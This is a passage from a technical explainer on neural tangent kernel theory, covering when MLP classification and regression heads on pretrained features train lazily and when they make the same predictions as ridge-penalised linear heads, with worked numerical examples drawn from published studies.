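Δ = ‖K_T − K₀‖ / ‖K₀‖

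For the two-photograph table with 2 on the diagonal and 0.942 off it, R is 0 and Δ is 1 if training doubles every entry, whereas R is 0.36 and Δ is 0.85 if training flips the sign of the off-diagonal entries. Linear theory holds much better after the doubling, despite the larger Δ. If the kernel is c(t)K₀ at time t, the errors obey dr/dt = −c(t)K₀r, so the network trains like the linearised model at a different speed. The predictions after long training are also the same, provided the kernel values with new photographs change by the same factor. Rotation changes which patterns the network fits first and what it predicts for new photographs.

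Matveev and colleagues trained CNNs to tell airplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10 photographs shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels, with 2,048 training and 2,000 test images. The networks had 2 to 32 convolutional layers with 16 to 256 channels and tanh activations, which are smooth and level off at ±1. They then averaged over positions and applied a linear layer to produce the output. For tanh networks whose constant terms start with variance 1, the critical value of σ_w² is 3.44, which Matveev and colleagues compared with 1 (ordered) and 5 (chaotic). They subtracted each network's starting output from its later output and ran gradient descent on the squared error of the whole training set, with a step size of one over the largest eigenvalue of the starting kernel table. Training stopped when the mean squared error reached 0.1, or after 100,000 steps.

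The MLPs received the same images as lists of 768 numbers. They had 9C neurons per layer, which gave each neuron as many inputs as a neuron in a CNN with C channels and 3 × 3 filters. Matveev and colleagues plot both kinds of network against L/C. For an MLP, L/C is nine times L/n, the ratio of layers to neurons per layer, so a head with L/n = 0.125 would be near 1.1 on their axis.

At the start of training, the dispersion followed the pattern that Seleznova and Kutyniok had proved for ReLU networks. It grew with the ratio of depth to width, L/n, in the critical and chaotic phases and stayed small in the ordered phase. Matveev and colleagues estimated the dispersion from 1,000 random initializations for each of 16 images. For MLPs, the curves for different widths coincided in the critical and chaotic phases, so L/n alone determined the dispersion there. For CNNs, the curves coincided only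 in the critical phase.

The kernel's rotation generally increased with the ratio of depth to width in all three phases. In ordered CNNs with 256 channels, adding layers raised the rotation tenfold while the initial dispersion barely changed. The rank correlation between dispersion and rotation was only 0.45 across all ordered CNNs, and it was stronger in the other two phases. A kernel that is nearly identical for every random seed can therefore still rotate substantially during training, so measuring its spread at initialisation does not replace measuring the kernel again afterwards.

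Slow training may explain part of this rotation. Deep ordered networks have badly conditioned kernels, so they may need more steps to reach the same error, which would give the kernel more time to change. The deepest ordered networks of both kinds did not train.

MLPs and CNNs deviated from linear theory in different ways. In critical and chaotic MLPs, Δ became small as the ratio decreased, so the kernel was nearly constant, as the infinite-width theorem predicts. In CNNs with a small ratio, Δ was of order 1, but the kernel rotated little and changed mainly in size. This is a milder failure of linear theory than the value of Δ suggests. CNN kernels also rotated considerably more than those of MLPs with the same initial dispersion.

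The deep MLPs generalised poorly even where their training error was low. In the critical phase, their test accuracy fell as the ratio of depth to width grew, and in the chaotic phase it dropped to chance. The CNNs' test accuracy stayed near 90% in every phase, except at the largest ratios in the chaotic phase.

Matveev and colleagues call their study preliminary. It uses one binary task, one family of CNNs and three training seeds per configuration, and experiments on finite networks can't establish what happens when depth and width both go to infinity. The MLP results are a closer match than the CNN results for an MLP head on pretrained features, but those features differ from pixels, and most heads use ReLU or a similar activation. The trend with L/n probably transfers better than any particular value of R.

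### Residual heads

A residual layer, or block, adds its output to its input. Hayou and Yang (2023), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks*, studied the version

y_ℓ = y_(ℓ−1) + (1/√L) W_ℓ σ(y_(ℓ−1))

where W_ℓ has random entries of variance 1/n. They proved that, at the start of training, similarities between the signals of different inputs converge to the same limit whichever of width and depth goes to infinity first, and also if both grow together. In this sense, the two limits commute. In plain MLPs they don't. Hayou and Yang simulated MLPs with 500 layers and found a nearly Gaussian output with 10,000 neurons per layer but a heavy-tailed one with 500.

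The factor 1/√L keeps the fluctuations from growing with depth. The squared length of y_ℓ is the previous squared length plus a cross term (2/√L) y · Wσ(y) and a term of order 1/L whose fluctuations are smaller. Since the ReLU keeps about half of the squared length, the cross term has a relative variance of about 2/(Ln). Over L layers this adds up to about 2/n, which does not depend on L. For eight layers of 64 neurons, the relative variance of the signal's squared length is about 0.03, compared with 0.83 in a plain head.

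The kernel behaves similarly. *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks (2023)* finds that its variance at initialisation scales like 1/n and does not grow with depth. Littwin, Galanti and Wolf (2020), in *On Random Kernels of Residual Architectures*, bound the dispersion of residual ReLU networks from above by approximately

exp(5m/n + (C/n) Σ_ℓ α_ℓ/(1 + α_ℓ))

where m is the number of weight layers inside each block, C is a constant, and √α_ℓ multiplies the output of block ℓ. With α_ℓ = 1/L the sum stays below 1, whatever the depth. With α_ℓ = 1, an ordinary residual connection without down-scaling, the sum is L/2, and the bound again grows with L/n.

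Littwin and colleagues checked this with 5,000 random initializations of networks of width 500. The relative variance of the kernel stayed roughly constant with depth for residual networks and grew exponentially for plain ones. They also used the gradients of a single randomly initialized network as features for kernel regression on 2,000 MNIST digits. As they added layers at a fixed width, accuracy approached that of the infinite-width kernel for residual networks and clearly worsened for plain ones.

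*Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks (2023)* shows that the width and depth limits no longer commute if the main branch, y_(ℓ−1) in the formula, is also scaled down. Each layer's direct contribution then decays exponentially with the number of layers above it, and the network behaves like a plain MLP.

These results describe the start of training. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (Zhang and Hayou, 2026) shows that the two limits also commute after any fixed number of gradient steps, for networks without activations whose width scaling follows the maximal update rule. With gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, the output of a network of width n and depth L is within order 1/√n + 1/√L of its limit. Without clipping, the output still converges in probability, but its mean square after one step goes to infinity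 with depth at every fixed width, because rare seeds produce very large updates.

Commuting depth and width limits are not evidence that a network trains lazily. A residual head with 1/√L scaling has a predictable kernel at initialisation, but the parameterisation and output scale still determine whether training changes that kernel.

### Very deep heads that are wider still

One can keep L/n near zero in a very deep head by making it much wider than it is deep. The random fluctuations then disappear, but the infinite-width kernel itself deteriorates with depth. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, analyse this case for plain ReLU networks without constant terms. They scale the kernel so that K(x,x) = 1 and prove that its value for any two different inputs on the unit sphere tends to ¼ at a rate of 1/L. Applying the infinite-width recursion to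 the photographs gives:

| Cosine between feature vectors | 1 hidden layer | 2 hidden layers | 8 hidden layers | Infinite depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

In the limit, every new photograph is equally similar to all 2,000 labelled ones. Kernel regression then fits the training labels but predicts the same rating for every new photograph. That rating is the sum of the labels divided by 2,003, which is nearly their average.

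St-Arnaud and colleagues show that the prediction can still depend on the input if depth grows slowly enough with the size of the dataset and training stops early. The kernel loses its detail at a depth of order 1/√(1 − ρ), where ρ is the cosine between two inputs after the first hidden layer. This is about 10 for near-duplicates with cosine 0.99 and about 1.4 for a pair with cosine 0.5. Training has to stop well before a time of one over the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel table, or the near-duplicates make the fit unstable.

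## Loss function, step size and stopping time

Most of the guarantees so far assume squared loss and gradient flow. But many heads are classifiers, which people usually train with cross-entropy, in finite steps, and often with Adam. Any of these can take a head out of the lazy regime even if its width and output scale would otherwise keep it there.

### Why cross-entropy keeps the weights moving

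Suppose the judge answers a yes-or-no question about each of the 2,000 photographs instead of rating it. The head's output f is now a logit, which the sigmoid turns into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) of "yes". The cross-entropy loss is −ln p for a photograph labeled "yes" (y = 1) and −ln(1 − p) for one labeled "no" (y = 0), and its slope with respect to f is p − y. With more classes, softmax replaces the sigmoid, and the slope with respect to each class's logit is that class's predicted probability minus its target.

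The slope of the squared loss with respect to the output f is f − y, which is zero when f = y, so the weights can stop changing there. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit is p − y, where p is the predicted probability. For a label of 0 or 1, this slope is never zero because p lies strictly between 0 and 1 at every finite logit, so no finite logit minimizes the loss.

A single "yes" photograph with a constant kernel value of 2 shows how slowly this happens. Its logit starts at 0 and obeys df/dt = 2(1 − p), which has the solution

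f + e^f = 1 + 2t

The logit is 2.9 at time 10, 7.6 at time 1,000 and 12.2 at time 100,000. By then the weights of the linearised head have moved a distance of 12.2/√2 = 8.6. Under squared loss with a target of 1, they would move only 0.7 before stopping. The gradient features of the linearised head stay constant however far its weights move, but those of the real head change as it trains.

Yu, Tian and Chen prove in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* that, at any finite width, every training logit goes to infinity if the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent-kernel matrix stays above some positive constant. At least one weight's distance from its initial value also goes to infinity. The labels don't need to be linearly separable in the features, because a kernel matrix with positive eigenvalues can fit any labels.

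They then argue by contradiction. If the kernel stayed close to its infinite-width limit forever, its smallest eigenvalue would stay positive, so the logits would diverge. In a ReLU network, that would make the kernel itself grow without bound. At every width, some kernel value must therefore drift from its limit by at least

λ₀/(2N²)

where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting table and N is the number of examples. With the eigenvalues of the two-photograph example, this is 1.058/8 = 0.13, against diagonal entries of 2. With 2,000 photographs and a smallest eigenvalue of at most 1.06, it is about 10⁻⁷, which would make no practical difference.

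The evidence for a large drift is experimental. Yu and colleagues used a step size of 0.5 to train a four-layer network of width 500 to tell odd from even MNIST digits. The kernel values at three selected inputs kept growing over 100,000 passes through the data. It is still unknown whether they go to infinity. Few people train a head for that long, and wide networks stay close to the kernel model early in training.

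### Distance penalties and softened labels

Plenk and colleagues describe two ways to keep a classifier lazy in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*. Both linearise the logits and treat the softmax as part of the loss, which avoids the kernel change that Liu and colleagues found in softmax outputs. One can add a penalty on the distance from the starting weights,

½β‖θ − θ₀‖²

or use targets that give every class a positive probability. Label smoothing does the latter, for example by replacing targets of 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05.

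Either change is enough to keep a network close to its linearised model if the network has smooth activations, uses the NTK parameterisation and is trained by gradient flow. With high probability over the random initialisation, the network stays within order (log m)^c/√m of the linearised model for all inputs and all training times, where m is the width and c depends only on the architecture. With label smoothing and an ordinary softmax, the guarantee covers the probabilities but not the raw logits, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

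Gradient flow never increases the penalised loss, so the penalty ½β‖θ − θ₀‖² can't exceed the starting loss C₀, and the weights stay within √(2C₀/β) of their starting values. A wide enough network is nearly linear within any fixed distance of its starting weights. The penalty also adds β to every eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, so in a wide enough network the gradient decays exponentially and the weights converge.

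With β = 0.01, the linearised logit for the single photograph with kernel value 2 stops at 3.9, a probability of 98%. If the target is smoothed to 0.95 instead, the logit stops at ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9.

The penalised linear model has no closed-form solution, but its endpoint solves a convex problem with one unknown per photograph. At the labelled photographs, the final logits f and probabilities p satisfy

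K(p − y) + β(f − f₀) = 0

and the prediction for a new photograph is f₀(z) − k(z)ᵀ(p − y)/β. This is kernel logistic regression, the classification counterpart of the kernel ridge regression used for ratings.

The guarantees have large constants. For 2,000 photographs and a head that starts at zero output, C₀ is 2,000 × ln 2 ≈ 1,386. With β = 0.01, the weights could move a distance of up to 527, more than half the length of the starting weight vector (887). In the proof, the error bound grows like 1/β³ for small β, so if β is halved, the network must be about 64 times as wide to keep the same guarantee.

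For label smoothing, the required width grows inversely with a constant that the proof bounds from below by ½e^(−C₀/ε), where ε is the smallest target probability. For ε = 0.05 this bound is about e^(−27,700), so the theorem gives no guarantee at any feasible width. A real head may still be nearly linear, since the proof allows for the worst case.

Plenk and colleagues repeated the MNIST odd-or-even task with a four-layer fully connected network and followed the kernel's diagonal entries at three images:

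| Training | Kernel during training |
|---|---|
| Targets of 0 and 1, no penalty | Diverged |
| Label smoothing, no penalty | Settled, but noticeably far from its starting value |
| Distance penalty with β = 0.01 | Stayed almost constant, even at fairly low width |

The distance penalty is therefore the better choice for a head trained from random initialisation. Three diagonal entries can show growth but not rotation, so one should still compare the whole kernel table before and after training.

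Ordinary weight decay is no substitute, because it pulls the weights towards zero instead of towards θ₀. In an infinitely wide network under gradient flow, it eventually drives the output to zero for every input. The value of β also depends on whether the loss is summed or averaged over examples. The theorem sums it, so β = 0.01 in the theorem corresponds to 0.000005 when the loss is averaged over 2,000 photographs.

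### The largest stable step

With squared loss, each gradient descent step of size η multiplies the linearised head's error along a kernel eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. If η exceeds 2/λ, this factor is below −1, and the error flips sign and grows at every step. The step size therefore can't exceed 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue, without the error growing.

For the 1,024-neuron head and the 2,000 photographs, λ_max is about 1,885, so the step size limit is 0.00106 if the loss is half the sum of squared errors and 1.06 if it is the mean squared error. At half the limit, patterns with eigenvalues near 1.06 need about 8,200 steps to reach 1% of their starting error. For two-class cross-entropy, the second derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is p(1 − p), which is at most ¼, so the linearised head is stable for steps at least four times as large as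 with squared error.

### What happens above the limit

A real head can survive steps that would make its linearised model diverge. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, explain how with a model that has exact update equations. It is a network with m hidden neurons and no activation function, f = (1/√m) Σⱼ vⱼuⱼ, trained with squared loss on one example with input 1 and label 0. Its tangent kernel is a single number λ, and one step changes both f and λ:

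f → (1 − ηλ + η²f²/m) f
λ → λ + (ηf²/m)(ηλ − 4)

In an infinitely wide network, the terms divided by m vanish, λ never changes and f diverges for η above 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the starting kernel. At finite width, f grows until f² is comparable to m. If η is below 4/λ₀, the second equation then pulls λ down. Once λ falls below 2/η, the error shrinks and training converges. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect. Starting from f = 1 and λ₀ = 2 with m = 1,024, the equations give:

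| Step size η | ηλ₀ | Largest output during training | Final kernel (2 at start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.995 |
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 1.60 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 19.5 | 0.12 |
| 2.1 | 4.2 | Diverges | – |

A step size only 10% above the limit lowers the kernel by a fifth, in a network that is otherwise very lazy. Widening the network delays the drop but doesn't prevent it, because the number of steps f needs to grow to order √m increases like log m.

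In experiments with deeper nonlinear networks and squared loss, Lewkowycz and colleagues found the same three regimes. The kernel was constant at step sizes below 2/λ₀, and for ReLU networks the largest usable step size was about 12/λ₀ instead of 4/λ₀. The loss spike lasted fewer than ten steps.

After the catapult, the network can become nearly linear again, around different weights. In one experiment, linearising a one-hidden-layer ReLU network after ten training steps gave a linear model that matched the network's accuracy for step sizes up to about 4/λ₀. A linear model can therefore still work after training with a large step size, but its features must be computed after the loss spike, and the kernel formulas for random starting weights no longer apply.

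Theory is less complete for cross-entropy. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) finds a catapult effect for logistic loss that depends on how separable the data are, but it covers only networks without activation functions.

*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) studies wide networks under standard width scaling, with one step size for all layers. It confirms that with squared loss, the step size has to shrink at least as fast as 1/m, where m is the width. With cross-entropy, training stays stable for step sizes up to order 1/√m. The logits grow with width, but the slope of the loss in each logit, p − y, can't exceed 1 in size, so the gradients stay bounded. At step sizes of order 1/√m, the hidden layers from the second onwards learn features at any width.

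The same analysis predicts that the first hidden layer hardly changes. A wide head with one hidden layer would therefore not learn features this way, but a deeper head could. In experiments on image data, networks with up to 16,384 neurons per layer closely matched the predicted limits.

### Stability limits that move during training

A step size that is stable at the start of training can become unstable later. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, during full-batch gradient descent. The sharpness tended to rise to 2/η, where η is the step size, and then hover there, while the loss jumped up and down but fell over longer periods. They call this regime the edge of stability. When they trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with steps small enough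 to avoid this regime, the sharpness climbed from 6.3 to 2,227.6.

With squared loss, the linearised model has constant sharpness, so a large rise in sharpness during training is a sign that the tangent kernel has changed. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) connects this rise to feature learning. Cohen and colleagues saw less sharpening in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, so a small head on good pretrained features may also sharpen little. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) also finds more sharpening in deeper networks and with larger batches, but does not count width as a key factor because the evidence on it is inconsistent.

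The kernel's eigenvectors also rotate at the edge of stability. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained a four-layer network with squared loss on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. They used different step sizes and stopped each run at roughly the same loss. Larger steps produced kernel matrices K that matched the labels y better, as measured by yᵀKy/(‖y‖²‖K‖), which is 1 if K is proportional to yyᵀ.

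In one run, the match improved by 0.003 to 0.007 per step while the sharpness was falling, and barely improved or got worse while the sharpness was rising. A small vision transformer behaved similarly. Two heads with equal training loss can therefore have different kernels just because they were trained with different step sizes.

Under cross-entropy, sharpness is a poor measure of how the tangent kernel changes. Late in training, Cohen and colleagues saw the sharpness drop while the kernel's largest eigenvalue kept rising. The sharpness dropped because the loss flattens as the predictions become confident. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) gives an example in which the sharpness rises above 2/η although no neuron switches on or off. It rises because the logits move closer to zero, where the logistic loss is most curved. For a classifier, it is better to measure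 the kernel of the logits directly.

### Momentum and Adam

Momentum adds a fraction γ of the previous update to each new one. For a quadratic loss, such as the linearised head's squared loss, Cohen and colleagues prove that the largest stable eigenvalue is (2 + 2γ)/η for Polyak momentum and (2 + 2γ)/((1 + 2γ)η) for Nesterov momentum. With γ = 0.9, the largest stable step for the 1,024-neuron head rises from 0.00106 to 0.0020 with Polyak momentum and falls to 0.0007 with Nesterov momentum. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, the sharpness rose to these limits and levelled off. Lewkowycz and colleagues leave open whether momentum produces a catapult effect, and the classification theorem of Plenk and colleagues covers only gradient flow.

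Adam rescales each weight's gradient, so the errors r no longer follow dr/dt = −Kr, even when the model is exactly linear. When there are more weights than labels, Adam can end at a perfect fit other than the one nearest the starting weights, and the kernel formulas then predict the wrong function. Adding a penalty on distance from the starting weights to the loss removes this ambiguity for the linearised head, because the penalised loss has only one minimum.

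Haas and colleagues argue that, under standard initialisation, Adam with a step size proportional to 1/m keeps the updates of hidden layers after the first the same size at every width. A deep head trained this way keeps learning features however wide it is. These scaling arguments don't bound the gap between an Adam-trained head and its linearised model.

### Choosing a loss, a step size and a stopping time

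Squared loss on labels of ±1 is the simplest way to keep a classification head close to its linear model. The targets are finite, and the time-dependent bound of Boix-Adserà and Littwin applies if the activation is smooth. However, the outputs are not probabilities. Haas and colleagues also found that eight-layer networks under the standard rule reached clearly higher training accuracy with cross-entropy than with squared loss, though the difference was much smaller under the maximal update rule.

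If the head must output probabilities, cross-entropy with a penalty on the weights' distance from their starting values is the best-supported choice. It requires storing a copy of the starting weights and searching over the penalty strength β. A larger β keeps the head more linear but pulls its predictions towards their starting values, so the head underfits patterns with small kernel eigenvalues.

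Without a penalty, stopping early limits the drift. For the single photograph, the weights move a distance proportional to the logit. A head stopped at a logit of 3, or a probability of 95%, has moved about three times as far as one fitted to a target of 1 with squared loss, and a head stopped at a logit of 12 has moved twelve times as far. But when training stops, the model may still mislabel photographs that are hard to tell apart.

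A step size of 1/λ_max, half the stability limit of 2/λ_max, is a reasonable starting point for plain gradient descent, and one should recompute λ_max during training. Training takes longer with smaller steps. In one cross-entropy experiment by Cohen and colleagues, it took 3,700 iterations with a step small enough to avoid the edge of stability and 1,000 with a larger one.

Small steps may also reduce accuracy. Lewkowycz and colleagues trained a one-hidden-layer ReLU network on 512 MNIST images, and it was most accurate at step sizes well above 2/λ₀, near the largest usable step. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the advantage of large steps disappeared when every run had the same product of step size and number of steps, so in that case small steps only needed more iterations.

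## When an MLP head makes the same predictions as a linear head

A lazy MLP head can fit patterns that a linear head can't, because its kernel K(u) is nonlinear in the cosine u between two feature vectors. But the two heads make nearly the same predictions on new photographs if the features spread over so many directions that 2,000 labels are too few for the MLP head to learn anything nonlinear, if training stops early, or if the labels are linear in the features.

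### Features that vary equally in every direction

The kernel of the ReLU head has the power series

K(u) = 1/π + u + 3u²/(2π) + 5u⁴/(24π) + …

Suppose the features are centred and isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in all 768 directions. The cosine between two random photographs then has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√768 ≈ 0.036, so the terms from u² onwards are tiny off the diagonal of the kernel table. On the diagonal u is 1, and the same terms add up to 2 − 1 − 1/π ≈ 0.68. This gives

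K ≈ (1/π) 11ᵀ + ZZᵀ + (1 − 1/π) I

where 11ᵀ is the table filled with ones and the rows of Z are the unit-length feature vectors. The head's kernel table therefore acts like a constant plus the linear head's kernel plus 0.68 times the identity. The last term enters the prediction formula exactly where a ridge penalty would, so a lazy head has an implicit ridge of 0.68 even if nobody adds a penalty.

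The quadratic term's entries are small, but the table has four million of them, so dropping the term is justified only if their combined effect is also small. The values of 3u²/(2π) average 0.0006, and this average can be added to the constant. The remainders vary by about 0.0009 per entry. If these variations all aligned, they could stretch a vector by a factor of 1.8, which is more than the implicit ridge. For random photographs they mostly cancel, and the largest stretch is about 2 × √2,000 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.08.

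This cancellation is the hard part of the proof by El Karoui (2010), in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*. He considers kernel tables with entries f(xᵢ · xⱼ/d) when the number of examples n and the dimension d grow in proportion. The table approaches

(f(0) + f″(0) tr(Σ²)/(2d²)) 11ᵀ + f′(0) XXᵀ/d + (f(τ) − f(0) − τf′(0)) I

where X holds the examples, Σ is their covariance, tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and τ = tr(Σ)/d is the typical diagonal value of XXᵀ/d. The largest stretching factor of the difference goes to zero, so every eigenvalue of the table converges too. The theorem requires that no direction has unbounded variance, and that the examples are linear mixtures of independent, centred variables with slightly more than four finite moments.

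It also requires f to be smooth near 0 and near τ, but the ReLU kernel has infinite slope at u = 1. This is not a problem for feature vectors of length 1, because every diagonal entry is then exactly 2. *The spectrum of random kernel matrices* (2012) also shows that, for a large class of distributions, the result requires little more than a kernel function that is differentiable at 0.

### The linear head that matches

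El Karoui's theorem describes the kernel table of the labelled examples. Sahraee-Ardakan, Emami and colleagues (2022), in *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions*, extend it to predictions. Under similar assumptions, the kernel method and a linear head with a constant term b and suitable penalties give the same prediction for a random new example in the limit. The linear head minimises

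Σᵢ (yᵢ − v · zᵢ − b)² + λ_v ‖v‖² + λ_b b²

The penalties depend on which weights of the MLP head train. For 768 isotropic features and a very wide head with no penalty of its own, they are:

| Trained weights | Constant part of the kernel | Coefficient of u | Implicit ridge | Matching λ_v | Matching λ_b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output weights only | 0.318 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Hidden weights only | 0.0004 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.0 | about 1,200 |
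| All weights | 0.319 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 2.1 |

To match the MLP head, the linear head's penalty on each term must equal the implicit ridge divided by that term's kernel coefficient. If only the MLP head's hidden weights are trained, its kernel has almost no constant term, so it behaves like a linear head with b fixed at zero. Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues also prove that the two models agree after every step of gradient descent from zero if the linear head's inputs are scaled correctly.

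They tested this with 1,500 Gaussian features and labels from a random ReLU network with two hidden layers. The tangent-kernel method and the matching linear model had almost identical test errors at every training set size. The test error of a trained network with 20,000 hidden neurons was close to theirs. The labels were nonlinear in the features, but none of the three models could exploit the nonlinearity.

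The agreement holds only for typical new examples. In the earlier two-photograph example, the two heads gave very different predictions for a photograph with features opposite to those of the +1 photograph. The theorem allows this difference because a random photograph almost never has features opposite to those of a labelled one.

The heads also disagree on the labelled photographs. The MLP head, fully trained without a penalty, reproduces all 2,000 ratings exactly, whereas the matching linear head has a ridge penalty and misses most of them. Misiakiewicz and Montanari describe the fitted function as a smooth part plus narrow spikes at the training points. The spikes fit the noise in the ratings and whatever else the smooth part misses, but they add almost nothing to the error on new examples.

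Because of the implicit ridge, an MLP head can predict better than an ordinary linear head without learning anything nonlinear. Suppose the features are isotropic Gaussian and the part of the ratings that is linear in them has variance 1. If the rest of the ratings has variance 0.68, ridge theory gives a squared error in estimating the linear part from 2,000 ratings of 0.42 for a linear head with no penalty and 0.27 for a very wide lazy MLP head. If the rest has variance only 0.1, the linear head has the lower error, 0.06 against 0.12, because the MLP head's implicit ridge of 0.68 shrinks its predictions too much. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning the linear head's penalty.

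With 1,024 neurons, the implicit ridge is less uniform than the formula implies. The output layer contributes only 1,024 features, so its part of the kernel table is zero in at least 976 of the 2,000 directions. In those directions only the hidden layer contributes to the ridge, which is about 0.5. If only the output weights train, those directions have no ridge and the head can't fit all the ratings. Kim (2026) studies heads of this kind in *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* and finds that how well the average kernel predicts their errors depends on the random deviation of the kernel table, multiplied by the inverse of the sum of the average table and the ridge, and not on width alone. A small explicit penalty can therefore make even a fairly wide head deviate from the wide-head prediction.

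### How many labels a nonlinear pattern needs

With isotropic features, the lazy head treats all polynomial patterns of the same degree alike and divides a fixed amount of kernel among them. There are about dᵏ/k! independent patterns of degree k. For d = 768 the exact numbers are:

| Degree | Independent patterns | Examples per pattern with 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 768 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 295,295 | 0.007 |
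| 3 | about 76 million | 0.00003 |

The quadratic term of K(u) has a coefficient of 0.477. Each quadratic pattern therefore has an eigenvalue of about 2,000 × 0.477/295,295 ≈ 0.003 in the kernel table, much smaller than the implicit ridge of 0.68. If the ratings followed a single quadratic pattern, the head would recover at most about half a percent of it on new photographs.

*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this counting argument for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. If n lies well between dᵏ and dᵏ⁺¹, kernel ridge regression learns only the best polynomial approximation of degree k, and no other kernel that depends only on the angle between inputs does better. Learning structure of degree k therefore takes on the order of dᵏ examples. The head in the running example has n = 2,000 and d = 768, so n ≈ d^1.14,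 which is in the linear range.

The error falls in steps as the number of labels grows. Misiakiewicz and Montanari note that the error can rise to a peak near n = dᵏ/k!, where the head has just enough labels to fit the patterns of degree k. They also say the rule covers the tangent kernels of fully connected networks of any depth, so extra hidden layers don't help a lazy head learn quadratic patterns from fewer labels.

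The rule assumes that the kernel has a term of every degree, but the kernel of the one-hidden-layer ReLU head has no cubic term. Ghorbani and colleagues avoided this problem in their simulations by shifting the activation to max(0, z − 0.5).

Width sets a similar limit. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a number of neurons well above d (the number of input features) but well below d², training only the output weights is equivalent to fitting a linear model, and training linearised hidden weights is equivalent to fitting a quadratic one. In simulations with 20 to 100 features, training the output weights failed to learn a simple quadratic function, while training linearised hidden weights learned it but failed on a cubic one. Networks with a number of neurons proportional to d can represent both functions well if their hidden weights are chosen for the task, so the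 limitation comes from the fixed random features.

### Early in training

A network can also match a linear head for part of its training and leave the lazy regime later. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, prove this for heads with one hidden layer. When only the hidden weights train, the matching model is a linear head with a constant term, trained with the same step size. Their bound is

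(1/n) Σᵢ (fₜ(xᵢ) − f_lin,ₜ(xᵢ))² ≲ d^(−cα)  for all steps t up to T = c′ d log d/η

where c and c′ are unspecified positive constants, η is the step size for the mean squared error, and α is any fixed number between 0 and ¼. On new examples, the expected squared difference, capped at 1, obeys the same bound plus a term of order √(log T/n). The theorem assumes that:

- the inputs are centred, with no dominant direction, and are mixtures of independent variables without heavy tails;
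- both the number of examples and the number of neurons are at least of order d^(1+α);
- the starting output is zero, through symmetrised initialisation;
- the labels are bounded by 1, with no other restriction on them.

The proof compares the head's starting kernel table with the linear model's. The linear table has a largest eigenvalue of order n/d, and the difference between the tables is smaller by a factor of d^α. If every direction has a reasonable share of the variance, T is also long enough for the linear model to converge. In that case, the head learns the best linear fit before it learns nonlinear corrections.

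If the output weights of a ReLU head are trained, the head needs more neurons, of order d^(2+α), to match a linear model, because the kernel has a large constant part. The matching linear model also gains a feature that depends on the length of the input vector. In a test where the labels depended on that length, leaving out this feature made the linear model a much worse approximation of the head. Rescaling all input vectors to length 1 makes the extra feature constant, and it disappears.

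These results guarantee little for the running head. Its 1,024 neurons equal 768^1.04, so α is about 0.04 and d^(−0.04) is 0.77, before accounting for unknown constants. For the output layer, the theorem would need more than 590,000 neurons.

The linear phase would be distinct only if the linear patterns decayed much faster than the nonlinear ones. For 2,000 isotropic photographs and the summed squared loss, the constant pattern decays at a rate of about 640, the linear patterns at rates between 1.1 and 7.5, and all other patterns at about 0.7. The slowest linear patterns decay only slightly faster than the nonlinear ones, so no stopping time separates the two cleanly. With 20,000 photographs, the linear rates would be between 17 and 38, and the separation would be clear.

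Hu and colleagues saw such a separation in experiments. They trained a network with 256 neurons on 20,000 examples with 50 features, and its losses were indistinguishable from the linear model's for the first 1,000 steps. The network then kept improving after the linear model had stopped. They repeated the test on CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and horses, shrunk to 192 numbers each. A fully connected network and a convolutional network, each with four hidden layers, also followed the linear model for about 1,000 steps. These photographs don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so early linear learning probably occurs in more cases than the theorem covers.

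### Labels that are already linear in the features

If the ratings equal a linear function of φ(x) plus noise, the nonlinear part of the kernel has no signal to fit. The kernel K(u) contains the linear kernel, so with enough labels and a suitable penalty, both heads approach the same linear function, even if the features aren't isotropic. The ratings are more likely to be linear in pretrained features than in raw pixels. Classification networks usually end in a linear output layer, so pretraining pushes the extractor to make the pretraining classes linearly separable, and a related task may then be nearly linear too.

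The number of labels limits how closely the MLP head's predictions match the linear head's. The MLP head still fits the noise in its training ratings, and it uses some of its capacity on nonlinear patterns that a linear head can't represent. When the features vary mostly in a few directions, the error from fitting noise isn't confined to narrow spikes around the training photographs and can affect predictions for nearby photographs. An explicit penalty or early stopping reduces this error.

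### Real features are not isotropic

Pretrained features usually vary much more in some directions than in others. Let sᵢ be the variance of the centred features along the i-th direction. A simple measure of the effective dimension is

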